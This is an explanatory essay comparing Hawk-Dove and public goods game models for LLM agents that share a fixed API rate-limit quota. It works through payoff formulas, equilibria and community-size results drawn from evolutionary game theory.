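# Is dividing a fixed quota among AI agents a Hawk-Dove commons or a public goods game?

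## The shared quota and the two ways of modelling it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as reading a file or running a command, and uses each result to pick the next step. Each step requires another call to the model, and whoever runs the model can answer only a limited number of calls in a given time. Agents that work for one customer, or on one server, therefore share a limited supply of calls. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, offers two kinds of model for such a group. In a public goods game, the members decide whether to contribute to something that will benefit all of them. In the multiplayer Hawk-Dove game, the resource already exists, and the members decide whether to share it or try to take all of it. The two models lead to different predictions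 about how agents under one quota will behave, although either may seem to fit at first.

### Several agents under one limit

Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and the provider caps the traffic. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation, the caps apply to a whole organisation and cover both requests and tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per minute. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and two million input tokens a minute. OpenAI also sets its limits per organisation and per project, not per user. Neither company gives each agent its own share by default. An agent also does not increase the supply by starting helpers. In the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic counts requests from subagents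 (secondary agents that take over part of a task) towards the same usage limits as the main conversation.

A quota of this sort is a fixed pool, meaning a resource whose size in a given period does not depend on what its users do. It can change over months, since OpenAI, for instance, moves an organisation to a higher tier as its total purchases grow, but it is constant within any one minute. An overload is a period in which total requests exceed the pool's capacity. The API then rejects the excess requests with an error message, which often gives a number of seconds to wait. On OpenAI's API, a rejected request still counts towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending uses up quota without getting any work done.

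When a team runs its own machine, the limit is physical. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share one computer's memory and processor while the language model runs elsewhere. Each agent works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and by default has no information that other agents exist. If a command fails for lack of memory, the agent may keep retrying, which worsens the shortage. On a test machine with 4 GB of memory, 11 of 75 tasks failed when all of them ran at once without scheduling. Agents that share a quota of model calls instead of memory can retry just as blindly.

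In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe an overload on April 15, 2026, when they started 11 coding agents in parallel on a single API key. Three agents failed, two when the connection was reset and one on a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens, and that work was lost because an agent that fails mid-session typically cannot resume. The other eight finished because their requests happened to fall far enough apart. The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all eleven, so capacity was short only briefly. This is one incident, and all the traffic passed through one network proxy, so the failures may have come from the connection rather than the quota. Still, it shows that an agent competing for capacity can lose the work it has already done as well as the share it failed to get.

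Suppose, for example, that the pool is worth V = 60 points per minute. This matches the limit of 60 requests per minute that Anthropic's documentation uses as an illustration, if each request is worth one point to the agent that gets it. Suppose also that if an agent and a rival both try to take the whole pool, the agent gets nothing and loses K = 25 points, for the tokens it had already used on a session that then failed and the time it takes to start over. The 25 is a convenient number, not an estimate, because we can't tell from the failure of three agents how large such losses are relative to the value of a minute of quota.

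### Producing a good and consuming one

Both games are what social scientists call social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines these as situations in which each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting (acting for itself) than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, yet all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. One of its examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, during which the city asks residents to cycle or walk. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident does better by driving, but if they all drive, they all breathe worse air than if they had all cycled.

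Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, follow the sociologist Peter Kollock in dividing social dilemmas into two kinds. A public goods dilemma is about production. Cooperators give something up to create a benefit, which those who contributed nothing also enjoy. For example, when animals hunt together and divide the prey equally, each is tempted to leave the hunting to the others. A commons dilemma is about how the members consume a resource that exists before any of them acts.

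The difference is clearest when one more cooperator joins. In the simplest public goods game, V is the value each contributor adds and K is what each contributor gives up. With V = 60, one contributor and one free-rider divide 60 and get 30 each, before subtracting K from the contributor's share. If a second contributor joins, the three divide 120 and get 40 each, so both original members gain 10. Two agents sharing a fixed pool of 60 also get 30 each, but if a third, equally fair agent joins, everyone gets 20, so both original members lose 10.

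Broom and colleagues use this contrast to define the two dilemmas. A game is a commons dilemma if an additional cooperator never benefits anyone already in the group, and a public goods dilemma otherwise. An additional defector is unwelcome in both. By that test a per-minute quota looks like a commons, because a twelfth agent on the key adds no tokens. The classification is less obvious if the agents also do work that the others can use. Broom and colleagues consider a mixed game of this kind, with a fixed sum to share and contributions on top. It remains a commons dilemma only if the fixed part is so large that a newcomer's contribution can never make up for the smaller shares.

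Broom and colleagues use Hawk-Dove as their example of a commons dilemma. Doves share the pool equally, but if a hawk is present they flee and get nothing. A hawk fights any other hawks for the whole pool; one wins it, and each loser bears the cost K. Doves are cooperators only in comparison with hawks. They are also a drain on the others, Broom and colleagues remark, and the truly cooperative act would be to leave the group, if the rules allowed it.

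The harm in this game comes from K, the penalty for losing a fight. If K were zero, grabbing would only redistribute the quota, and there would be no dilemma. Four evenly matched hawks would take turns winning 60 and would average 15 a minute, exactly what four doves get by sharing. In the best-known commons, the overgrazed pasture that the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968, the harm comes from damage to the pasture itself. Dawes gives the example of a pasture that supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, but only 900 pounds each once there are eleven. The herdsman who adds the eleventh bull then has 800 pounds more than before, while the herd as a whole weighs 100 pounds less. A pasture regrows, so heavy use now leaves less for later, whereas a quota that refills every minute is the same size however heavily it was used before.

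Hawk-Dove also doesn't fully fit Dawes's definition, because defecting is not the better choice "no matter what" the others do. If the group has enough hawks, a player does better to flee with nothing than to join a fight and probably lose 25. Broom and colleagues therefore count the game as a full social dilemma only when the prize is large enough, relative to the penalty for losing, for the size of the group.

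Economists classify shared goods by two further properties, which are easy to confuse with the distinction between production and consumption. A good is rivalrous if one user's consumption leaves less for the rest. It is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Model calls under a shared limit are rivalrous. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models spread a limited budget over several problems, notes that computation spent on one task reduces what the other tasks can have. Whether the calls are excludable depends on settings. The provider shuts out anyone without a key, but every agent in the account can draw on the whole limit unless the customer sets separate caps. The Hawk-Dove commons and the public goods game differ in whether cooperators make anything. Rivalry alone does not separate them, because members of the simplest public goods game also divide up what the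 contributors make, so that good is rivalrous too.

Describing what either model predicts requires two notions of stability. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. Biology has a related idea for whole populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few newcomers who behave differently do worse and fail to spread. Such a strategy may be a mixture, such as playing hawk a fixed fraction of the time. LLM agents do not reproduce, but the people who deploy them can copy one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who adopt the model and general instructions of peers whose assistants earn more, and the biological concept applies fairly directly to that kind of imitation.

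### What turns on the choice of model

A developer who runs forty agents and can split both the agents and the quota has to choose between, say, ten groups of four and two groups of twenty. The two models suggest opposite choices. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) compares nine public goods games with Hawk-Dove in populations made up of communities, groups whose members interact almost only with each other. In the public goods games, cooperation spreads most easily when there are many small communities and the reward is high relative to the cost. Hawk-Dove gives mixed results but tends to favour cooperation in larger communities, and it requires the reward to be low relative to the cost. These results describe which strategy takes over a population in the long run, so anyone who uses either model to decide how to group forty agents is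 extrapolating.

The two models also imply different remedies. Raising V encourages cooperation in a public goods game, because each contribution then achieves more, but in Hawk-Dove it increases what an agent gains by grabbing the pool. (A real quota can grow until every agent has all it can use and no reason to fight, but the model leaves this out by assuming that hawks always want everything.) Lowering K has opposite effects in the two games. It helps in a public goods game, where K is what an agent gives up to contribute, but in Hawk-Dove K is the penalty that deters fighting. Agyemang and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and the API, queues their requests and automatically retries the ones that fail. In their tests on a simulated API, retrying helped more than any other single component. In the Hawk-Dove model, such a program makes each collision less harmful to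 the agents involved and so weakens their reason to hold back. Whether that matters in practice depends on whether agents respond to the incentive.

Researchers often use the public goods game to study how LLM agents behave in groups. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three agents decide in each of ten rounds whether to put 10 units into a common pot or keep them. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, depending on the condition, and divided it equally. The worst an agent can do in this game is keep its units, because there is no shared resource to overload. Willis and colleagues motivate their study with a rate-limited API that many assistants share, but only one of their three games is about consumption, and its pool regrows. The other two are a public goods game and a game in which enough players must contribute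 to avert a disaster. None of the three has a fixed pool over which agents can fight and lose.

Given a pool worth 60 a minute, a loss of 25 for an agent that fights and fails, and a group of known size, which model correctly predicts how many agents grab, how many share, and how those numbers change as more agents join? The payoffs may fit one model and the agents' behaviour the other. We can calculate the payoffs from the quota's rules, but only experiments can show how the agents behave, because an LLM agent does not necessarily choose the option with the highest payoff.

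## Theory: what each model rewards within one group

### The two-player game

Biologists devised Hawk-Dove to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. In many snake species, for instance, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that this restraint preserves the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether it also benefits the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies. A "Hawk" attacked dangerously until it was seriously injured or its opponent retreated. A "Mouse", which later authors renamed Dove, never attacked dangerously and fled from any opponent that did. Winning earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and an unhurt animal got up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest.

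Two Hawks lost an average of 19.5 points each, whereas a Mouse that met a Hawk gained 19.5 by running away early. A Hawk averaged 80 points against a Mouse, and two Mice averaged 29 each. Each strategy therefore earned more than the other when it was rare. In a population of only Hawks and Mice, the two would earn the same when about 57% of the animals were Hawks.

The standard version of the game leaves out the bonus and keeps only V and K. Two doves get V/2 each. A hawk takes all of V from a dove, which gets nothing. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win V or lose K, so each gets (V − K)/2 on average. If h is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk averages (V − hK)/2 more than a dove, so the share of hawks grows until h reaches V/K. *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models* (Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same result by modelling how fast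 each type multiplies. The share of hawks goes to V/K if V is below K, and to 1 if V is above K. With the simulation's values of V = 60 and K = 100, V/K is 60%, close to the 57% above. Galanthay and colleagues note that a constant V is appropriate when a resource renews rapidly, as a quota that refills every minute does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives this mixture as the game's only Nash equilibrium. This is true only if both players must follow the same strategy. When K exceeds V, one hawk facing one dove is also an equilibrium, because the dove would lose on average by fighting and the hawk would give up half the pool by sharing.

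In the running example V is 60 and K is 25, so hawk is the better choice against either a hawk or a dove. Both agents therefore play hawk and expect 17.5 points each, when they could have had 30 each by both playing dove.

### Payoffs in larger groups

For a group of n agents, let c be the number of doves and d the number of hawks, counting the agent whose payoff we want. In the version that Pires and Broom use, a dove gets

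$$\frac{V}{c} \text{ if } d = 0, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ if } d > 0,$$

while a hawk expects

$$\frac{V-(d-1)K}{d}.$$

The second formula follows from the rules of the fight, in which each of the d hawks has a 1-in-d chance of winning V and otherwise loses K. With V = 60 and K = 25, the payoffs are as follows.

| Hawks in the group | Each hawk expects | Each dove gets | Whole group expects |
|---|---|---|---|
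| 0 | – | 60/n | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | −3.75 | 0 | −15 |

The last column shows that a single hawk is unfair but not wasteful, because it takes everything but the group's total is still 60. Each hawk after the first reduces that total by 25. If the agents took turns being the only hawk, each would average V/n over time, the same as if they shared every minute.

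All of this assumes that the winner takes the whole pool, which ecologists call contest competition. Under scramble competition, each animal eats what it can reach, and a greedy one gets more than the others but still leaves them some. Agents that send requests to one API as fast as they can may be closer to a scramble, in which case the zero in the dove column is too low.

In the linear public goods game, c counts contributors and d counts free-riders. A contributor gets

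$$\frac{cV}{c+d} - K$$

and a free-rider gets the same without the −K. Every contribution adds V − K to the group's total, or 35 in the example, so the total has no ceiling other than the number of members. An agent that contributes gets back only V/n of what it adds. Contributing therefore pays for itself when V/n is greater than K, which means in groups smaller than V/K. That ratio is 2.4 here. In a pair, each agent recovers 30 of its own contribution for a cost of 25 and does well to contribute. In a group of three it recovers only 20, so nobody contributes, and all three get nothing when they could have had 35 each.

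Broom and colleagues found that uncertainty about group size favours contributing in public goods games that need no minimum number of contributors. An agent that is equally likely to be in a pair or in a group of four recovers 22.5 on average, against 20 in a group that always has three members, because the small group raises the average by more than the large group lowers it. They found no such simple rule for Hawk-Dove.

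### Where a commons turns into a public good

The definition of a commons dilemma, that an additional cooperator never benefits anyone already in the group, is an inequality. If R(c, d) is the payoff of any existing member, the game is a commons dilemma when

$$R(c+1,\,d) \le R(c,\,d)$$

for every possible c and d. Hawk-Dove passes. If there are no hawks, a new dove cuts each share from V/c to V/(c + 1). If there is a hawk, the doves get nothing before and after, and the number of doves doesn't enter the hawks' payoff at all.

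In the linear public goods game, a new contributor changes everyone's payoff by dV/(n(n + 1)), where d is the number of free-riders. The change is positive if the group has any free-riders, because they lower the average contribution and the newcomer raises it. If everyone already contributes, the change is zero, because each member gets V − K whatever the size of the group.

A good can be fixed in size without being a commons. In the Fixed Stag Hunt, which Broom and colleagues include, a reward of constant size appears only if at least a certain number of members contribute. This is a public goods dilemma because one more cooperator may bring the group up to that number, even though any further cooperators only make the shares smaller. A quota that several departments must jointly fund would be a good of this type until they had bought it.

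In the mixed game, which has both a fixed sum and contributions, Broom and colleagues write the fixed part as fV, where V is the amount one contributor adds. The n members share the total equally, so with c contributors, a free-rider gets (f + c)V/n and a contributor gets K less. A new contributor changes each existing member's payoff by (d − f)V/(n(n + 1)), where d is the number of free-riders, so the newcomer helps them only if d is greater than f. The game is a commons dilemma when a newcomer can never help, which requires f to be at least as large as the greatest possible number of other members.

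Suppose agents share a pool of 60 calls a minute, and each contributor saves the group 10 calls by storing results for the others to reuse. Then f is 6. In a group of ten with two free-riders, an eleventh agent that contributes lowers everyone's share from 14 calls to about 13.6. With eight free-riders, the newcomer raises it from 8 to about 8.2. The system would be a commons if it were limited to seven agents, but not if it allowed eight.

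However, the formal test concerns the effect of newcomers, not each agent's incentives. In the mixed game, an agent that contributes gains V/n and loses K, just as it would without the fixed part. Making the fixed part large enough therefore turns the game into a commons by definition without changing the temptation to free-ride. To predict behaviour under a quota, we also need to know what the agents are choosing. If the provider automatically hands out equal shares and the agents decide only whether to store results, the public goods payoffs describe their incentives correctly despite the fixed pool. If the agents decide how much to request, the payoffs from grabbing matter.

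### How many agents grab

Suppose a group has d hawks, where d is at least two. A hawk that switches to dove gets nothing because other hawks remain, so it stays a hawk as long as its expected payoff isn't negative, which requires d to be at most V/K + 1. A dove that switches to hawk becomes hawk number d + 1 and expects (V − dK)/(d + 1), so it stays a dove as long as d is at least V/K. In equilibrium, the number of hawks is therefore between V/K and V/K + 1. This range also holds when V is below K, where it gives a single hawk, because a lone hawk never gains by sharing. A group with no hawks is never in equilibrium, since any member could switch to hawk and take V instead of V/n.

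The number of hawks doesn't depend on group size, except that a group can't have more hawks than members. With V/K = 2.4, groups of two or three are all hawks, a group of four has three hawks and one dove, and a group of forty has three hawks and 37 doves. The fraction of cooperators therefore rises with group size in Hawk-Dove, whereas in the public goods game it falls from 100% to zero when the group grows from two members to three.

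Three hawks leave the group with 10 of the 60 points. A larger quota helps little. Doubling V to 120 raises the number of hawks from three to five, and four lost fights at 25 points each leave only 20 points. Halving K to 12.5 also produces five hawks, because smaller losses attract more of them, and still leaves 10 points. In general, the group expects V − (d − 1)K. If the group has enough members to supply the hawks, the limits on d keep this between zero and K, the loss from one fight, however large the quota.

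This equilibrium requires some agents to be hawks and the rest doves, but identical agents that can't communicate have no way to single out three of the group. The alternative is a mixed equilibrium, in which every agent plays hawk with the same probability h.

To find h we need the chance that a hawk wins. The group contains at least one hawk with probability 1 − (1 − h)^n, and in that case exactly one agent wins. Since the agents are identical, each has a 1/n share of that probability. An agent can win only if it plays hawk, so dividing by h gives its chance of winning once it has done so. A hawk that wins gets V, and one that doesn't loses K, so it expects

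$$(V+K)\,\frac{1-(1-h)^n}{nh} - K.$$

A dove gets V/n if all n − 1 others are doves too, so it expects

$$(1-h)^{n-1}\,\frac{V}{n}.$$

In equilibrium these two amounts are equal. The equation has no simple solution for large n, but it is easy to solve numerically. The table gives the results for V/K = 1 and for the running example.

| Agents | Hawk share, V/K = 1 | Chance of no hawk, V/K = 1 | Hawk share, V/K = 2.4 | Chance of no hawk, V/K = 2.4 |
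|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 11% | 85% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 4% | 19% | 8% | 3.3% |

Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, found the same pattern in a large population that forms random groups. Doves survive only if K is greater than V/(n − 1), and their share grows with group size, because a hawk in a larger group meets more hawks. With V = 60 and K = 25, doves survive only in groups of four or more.

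Agents can choose dove most of the time and still rarely share the pool. With forty agents in the running example, 92% of choices are dove, but only about one minute in thirty has no hawk. As groups grow further, the share of hawks falls towards zero, but their average number settles near 3.3 and the chance of having none levels off at just under 4%. An experimenter would find such a group highly cooperative by counting cooperative choices, but not by measuring how evenly the quota ends up distributed.

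In the mixed equilibrium, the group does even worse than with exactly three hawks. Hawks and doves expect the same payoff, so the group's expected total is n times a dove's, or V(1 − h)^(n−1). For ten agents, that is 1.6 points out of 60. Sometimes only one agent plays hawk, which wastes nothing, but sometimes five or six do.

These figures assume the agents choose independently. Forty copies of one model with the same instructions might instead all share in one minute and all grab in the next. The same 92% of dove choices would then mean that all forty shared in 92% of the minutes and played hawk against each other in the other 8%.

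### When taking and giving are the same game

One could object that production and consumption are two descriptions of the same situation. An agent that leaves 25 units in the pool has in effect given them to the others, so its restraint looks like a contribution. *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (Dawes, 1974) proved that the two descriptions are equivalent for some games.

His opening example has three players, each of whom secretly puts a blue or a red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its player a dollar. A red chip earns its player two dollars and costs each of the other players one. In another game, each player can pay two dollars to produce three, which the experimenter divides equally among all three players. If everyone pays, each ends up with a dollar, as when all chips are blue. If one refuses, that player gets two dollars and the others get nothing,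 as with one red chip. If nobody pays, nobody gets anything, as with three red chips. The payoffs also match when two players refuse, so the two games are the same.

In the general form of Dawes's commons game, each defector gains a fixed amount and causes a larger loss, which the group divides equally. Dawes showed that this game is equivalent to any social dilemma in which each added cooperator raises the payoffs of cooperators and defectors by the same constant amount. These include a game by the psychologist David Messick, in which workers pay to join a union and the chance that everyone wins a prize grows in proportion to the number who join, and the linear public goods game. With V = 60 and K = 25, we can describe an agent that refuses to contribute as taking 25 for itself and destroying 60 that belonged to the group.

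The equivalence does not hold for a pool of strictly fixed size. If taking only moves units from one agent to another, the others lose exactly what the taker gains. In a footnote, Dawes calls this case a redistribution of wealth that would "scarcely constitute" a dilemma. In a giving version of the game, agents would give up 25 to produce 25, which would leave no group better off.

Hawk-Dove turns the fixed pool into a dilemma by adding a cost of fighting, but that cost makes the payoffs nonlinear. In the linear public goods game, the gain from defecting is the same no matter what the others do. In two-player Hawk-Dove, switching from dove to hawk gains V/2 against a dove and (V − K)/2 against a hawk. These amounts are equal only if K is zero, and then there is no dilemma. In a group of four with V = 60 and K = 25, the gain from switching is 45 if no one else is a hawk, 17.5 if one other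 agent is, 3.3 if two are, and −3.75 if all three are.

The objection also depends on a fixed group size. For any single size, Dawes's taking game has an exact giving version. When he varies the size, he keeps each member's payoff from full cooperation constant. But in a fixed pool, that payoff is V/n, which shrinks as each new member joins.

A quota would fit Dawes's game if every agent that requested too much also destroyed a constant amount of capacity, perhaps because its rejected requests counted towards the limit. Restraint would then leave more usable capacity, so calling it a contribution would be accurate. But the pool would no longer be fixed in the relevant sense, because its usable capacity would depend on what the agents do. Even where the payoffs are identical, Dawes left open whether people behave the same under both descriptions, which only experiments can settle.

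He also warned that a dilemma may disappear when the same players meet repeatedly, since a player's choice now can influence what the others do later. Agents under a per-minute quota may meet up to 1,440 times a day. The equilibria above apply only to a single minute, or to agents that carry nothing over from one minute to the next.

### The match with Snowdrift

Two-player Hawk-Dove has an exact counterpart among the production games, the nonlinear game Snowdrift. A snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers, and each can shovel or wait. An open road is worth V to each driver. Clearing it reduces a lone shoveller's payoff by K, or each driver's by K/2 if both shovel. With V = 60 and K = 25, two shovellers get 47.5 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 35 and the other gets 60. If both wait, both get nothing.

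Subtracting 35 from every payoff doesn't change either driver's best choice. Each driver then gets 12.5 if both shovel and −35 if both wait. If only one shovels, the shoveller gets 0 and the other driver gets 25. These are the payoffs of Hawk-Dove with a pool of 25 and a penalty of 95. The pool is the 25 units of work that each driver would like to avoid, and waiting is the hawkish choice.

Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove diverge once a third player joins. In Snowdrift, one cooperator clears the road for everybody, including those who wait, whereas one defector in Hawk-Dove leaves every dove with nothing. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to who benefits, since everyone gains from a finished task but only one type of player gets anything from a contested resource. At equilibrium, Snowdrift has a single shoveller when V exceeds K, however many drivers are waiting, so large groups consist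 mostly of defectors. Hawk-Dove has a single hawk when K exceeds V, so large groups consist mostly of doves. An experiment with only two agents therefore can't show whether they treat a quota as something to produce or something to consume.

### Doves that defend the pool

Doves in the basic game always flee from hawks, even when 39 doves face one hawk. Chen and colleagues also study a variant in which a large enough fraction of doves can drive the hawks out. The doves lose some payoff for each hawk they expel and share what is left equally, while the hawks get nothing. If there are too few doves, they flee and the hawks fight as usual.

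Suppose a group has four agents, with V = 60 and K = 25, and three doves can expel a hawk at a total cost of 10. A lone hawk then gets nothing, while the three doves divide the remaining 50 and get 16.7 each. Four doves would get 15 each, so none has a reason to switch, and universal sharing becomes an equilibrium, which it never is in the basic game. The old equilibrium of three hawks and one dove also remains. A hawk that switched to dove would get nothing instead of 3.3, because two doves are too few to expel a hawk.

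Which of these equilibria a group reaches depends on where it starts. Chen and colleagues found the same dependence in large populations that form groups of five. If a single dove could expel the other four members, and each expulsion cost a fifth of the resource, doves took over from any starting point. When expulsion cost more, they took over only if they were common enough at the start. When expulsion needed more doves, a higher cost of fighting among hawks widened the range of starting points from which doves took over. Chen and colleagues' conditions imply that universal sharing holds if all the other members together can expel one hawk and leave it with less than an equal share.

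The model makes an important simplification by dividing the burden of defence equally among the doves, so no dove can leave the fighting to the rest. If doves could choose whether to help, defence would itself be a public good, which only some would provide but all would benefit from. Maynard Smith and Price's simulation shows how this free-riding can undermine defence. One of their five strategies, "Retaliator", behaved peacefully unless attacked and then struck back. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy earned more, but Mice earned just as much because nobody attacked them either. The number of Mice could therefore grow by chance. Once they made up more than 7% of the population, Retaliators lost ground to a strategy that occasionally attacked without provocation and kept attacking any opponent that didn't hit back.

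## Theory: how community size changes the outcome

The payoffs within a single group show what its members have reason to do, but a population usually contains many groups, and strategies can spread between them. Grabbing agents often do better than the sharing agents in their group, but a group where everyone shares does better than one where everyone grabs. Pires and Broom work out which of these differences matters more in a population of M communities with Q agents each. The answer depends on the community size Q, in opposite ways for the two games.

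### From one agent to the whole population

In the model, each community has its own place in a network. Each round, an agent either stays home or visits a neighbouring place, and all the agents in the same place play a game together. Pires and Broom study the limit in which agents almost always stay home. Members of different communities then rarely meet, so an agent's payoff comes from its own community.

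Strategies spread when one agent's strategy replaces another's, which happens more often between agents that spend more time together. Payoffs affect replacement through fitness, which equals 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. If w is zero, replacement is random and payoffs have no effect. Under weak selection, w is close to zero, so payoffs have only a slight effect.

Suppose all agents are hawks and one of them becomes a dove. Nearly all replacements happen within a community, so the dove strategy either spreads to all Q members of its own community or dies out before another community is affected. Occasionally an agent replaces a member of another community, which is more likely if its own community earns a lot. The newcomer's strategy then spreads through that community or dies out, again starting from one member. The number of dove communities rises or falls by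 one at a time until it reaches M or zero. If it reaches M, the dove strategy has taken over the whole population, which is called fixation.

The odds of gaining a dove community rather than losing one are the same however many dove communities there already are. They also don't depend on which communities are neighbours, so a ring of communities gives the same result as a star or a fully connected network.

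If chance alone decides the outcome, each agent's strategy reaches fixation with probability 1/(MQ), or 1 in 40 for forty agents. Pires and Broom count selection as favouring cooperation if a lone cooperator among defectors has a better chance than that and a lone defector among cooperators has a worse one. Under weak selection, both chances stay close to 1/(MQ). Doves therefore "win" only in the sense that selection slightly favours them, and any particular dove's strategy will probably still die out.

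### The condition for cooperation

With many communities and weak selection, cooperation wins if

$$\Delta > Q(\delta_D-\delta_C).$$

The left side compares whole communities. Δ is an agent's payoff in a community of cooperators minus its payoff in a community of defectors. The right side describes takeovers within a mixed community. δ<sub>C</sub> is how much selection raises the chance that one cooperator takes over a community of defectors, and δ<sub>D</sub> is the same quantity for one defector in a community of cooperators. Either can be negative. Multiplying by Q expresses them relative to 1/Q, the chance of a takeover without selection.

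Substituting Pires and Broom's definitions of the two terms makes the right side much simpler:

$$Q(\delta_D-\delta_C)=\sum_{c=1}^{Q-1}\left[R_D(c,\,Q-c)-R_C(c,\,Q-c)\right],$$

where R<sub>D</sub> and R<sub>C</sub> are the payoffs of a defector and a cooperator in a community with c cooperators. For each possible mixture, we take the defector's lead over a cooperator in the same community, and then add up the leads. Each mixture counts once because a strategy that spreads from one member to all Q has to pass through all of them.

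In the linear public goods game, everyone in a community of contributors gets V − K and everyone in a community of free-riders gets nothing, so Δ is V − K. In a mixed community, a free-rider is always exactly K ahead of a contributor. There are Q − 1 mixtures, so the condition is V − K > (Q − 1)K, or

$$\frac{V}{K}>Q.$$

This is the same limit as in a single group, where a contributor gets back more than it gives if the group is smaller than V/K. So under the update rules used so far, dividing the population into communities doesn't let contributors win if they each lose by contributing. In *The evolution of multiplayer cooperation and complex social behaviour*, the doctoral thesis that extends this work, Pires (2024) concludes that cooperation in this game needs a direct benefit to the individual. A stricter version of the game confirms this, since contributors who get back nothing from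 their own contribution never win under these rules, whatever the values of V, K, Q and M.

In Hawk-Dove, each member of a dove community gets V/Q and each member of a hawk community expects (V − (Q − 1)K)/Q. The difference is

$$\Delta=\frac{Q-1}{Q}K,$$

which doesn't contain V at all. Doves and hawks compete for the same pool, and a dove community is better off only by the fights it avoids.

In a mixed community doves get nothing, so the hawks' lead is simply their own payoff. Adding up (V − (d − 1)K)/d for every number of hawks d from 1 to Q − 1 gives VH − (Q − 1 − H)K, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(Q − 1). Doves therefore win if

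$$\frac{V}{K}<\frac{Q-1/Q-H}{H}.$$

| Community size Q | Contributors win if V/K is above | Doves win if V/K is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 18.3 |

In the running example, V = 60 and K = 25, so V/K is 2.4 and contributors win only in communities of two. Doves lose in communities of four but narrowly win in communities of ten. Ten is the smallest size at which they win, because the limit for nine is 2.27, which is below 2.4.

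### Why size works in opposite directions

The individual terms of the sum explain the difference. In a community of four, a lone hawk gets 60, each of two hawks expects 17.5 and each of three expects 3.3. These leads over doves add up to about 81, far more than Δ, the 18.75 by which an agent in a dove community outearns one in a hawk community. A community of ten adds six mixtures, those with four to nine hawks. In all of them hawks have a negative expected payoff, whereas doves flee and lose nothing. These six terms lower the hawks' total by about 65, to 15.5, while Δ rises slightly to 22.5 and becomes the larger of the two. From eleven agents upwards, the total is negative and doves have the advantage inside communities as well.

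In the public goods game, a free-rider earns 25 points more than a contributor in every mixture of the two. A pair has only one mixture, so the free-rider's total advantage is 25, which is less than the 35 points that separate a contributing community from a free-riding one. A community of three has two mixtures, so the total is 50, which is more than 35. Each further member adds another 25 to the total, while the 35 stays the same.

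The difference therefore comes from how defectors affect one another. A free-rider exploits contributors but doesn't reduce the advantage of free-riding over contributing. Hawks, however, harm one another, and a large community can contain many of them at once.

Very small groups protect hawks from this harm. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) notes that in a contest between two, a hawk can never end up with less than its opponent, because it beats a dove and ties with another hawk. In its example, the prize is 3 and the cost of fighting is 10, so doves make up 70% of a large population in equilibrium. Selection favours doves in a large finite population, but it still favours the hawk in a population of two, because a strategy spreads by doing better than others nearby, even if everyone does badly.

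A fixed pool does not by itself reverse the effect of community size. In the Fixed Stag Hunt, whose reward is also fixed, cooperation requires V/K to exceed Q², provided that the community has enough members to produce the reward. This threshold rises even faster with community size than the one in the linear game. In all nine of Pires and Broom's public goods games, the required V/K rises with Q wherever cooperation can win. It rises most slowly when cooperators share the work. In Snowdrift, V/K must exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/Q, so at V/K = 3 shovellers win in communities of up to ten.

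Snowdrift also provides a check on the formulas, because its two-player version is the same game as two-player Hawk-Dove. A snowdrift with value V and shovelling cost K corresponds to a pool of K and a penalty of 2V − K. The Hawk-Dove limit of 0.5 for pairs becomes V/K > 1.5, which is the Snowdrift limit for Q = 2. Adding a third member makes cooperation harder in Snowdrift, where V/K must exceed 1.83, and easier in Hawk-Dove.

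### Who gets compared with whom

Pires and Broom tested six rules for choosing which agent overwrites which. Four of them, where success is compared across the whole population, give the results above. One of the four picks a successful agent from anywhere in the population and lets it overwrite a random companion. Another picks an unsuccessful agent from anywhere and replaces it with a copy of a random companion.

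The other two rules compare success locally, only among the companions of an agent picked at random. Under one rule, the companions compete to overwrite that agent, and more successful companions are more likely to win. Under the other, the agent overwrites one of its companions, more likely one that is doing badly.

Local comparison helps cooperators for two reasons. First, the difference between communities counts twice, because an outsider gets in more easily when its own community is doing well and also when the community it enters is doing badly. Second, payoffs matter less inside a community. In a pair, they don't matter at all, because only one companion can overwrite the agent the rule has picked, so each strategy takes over the pair half the time.

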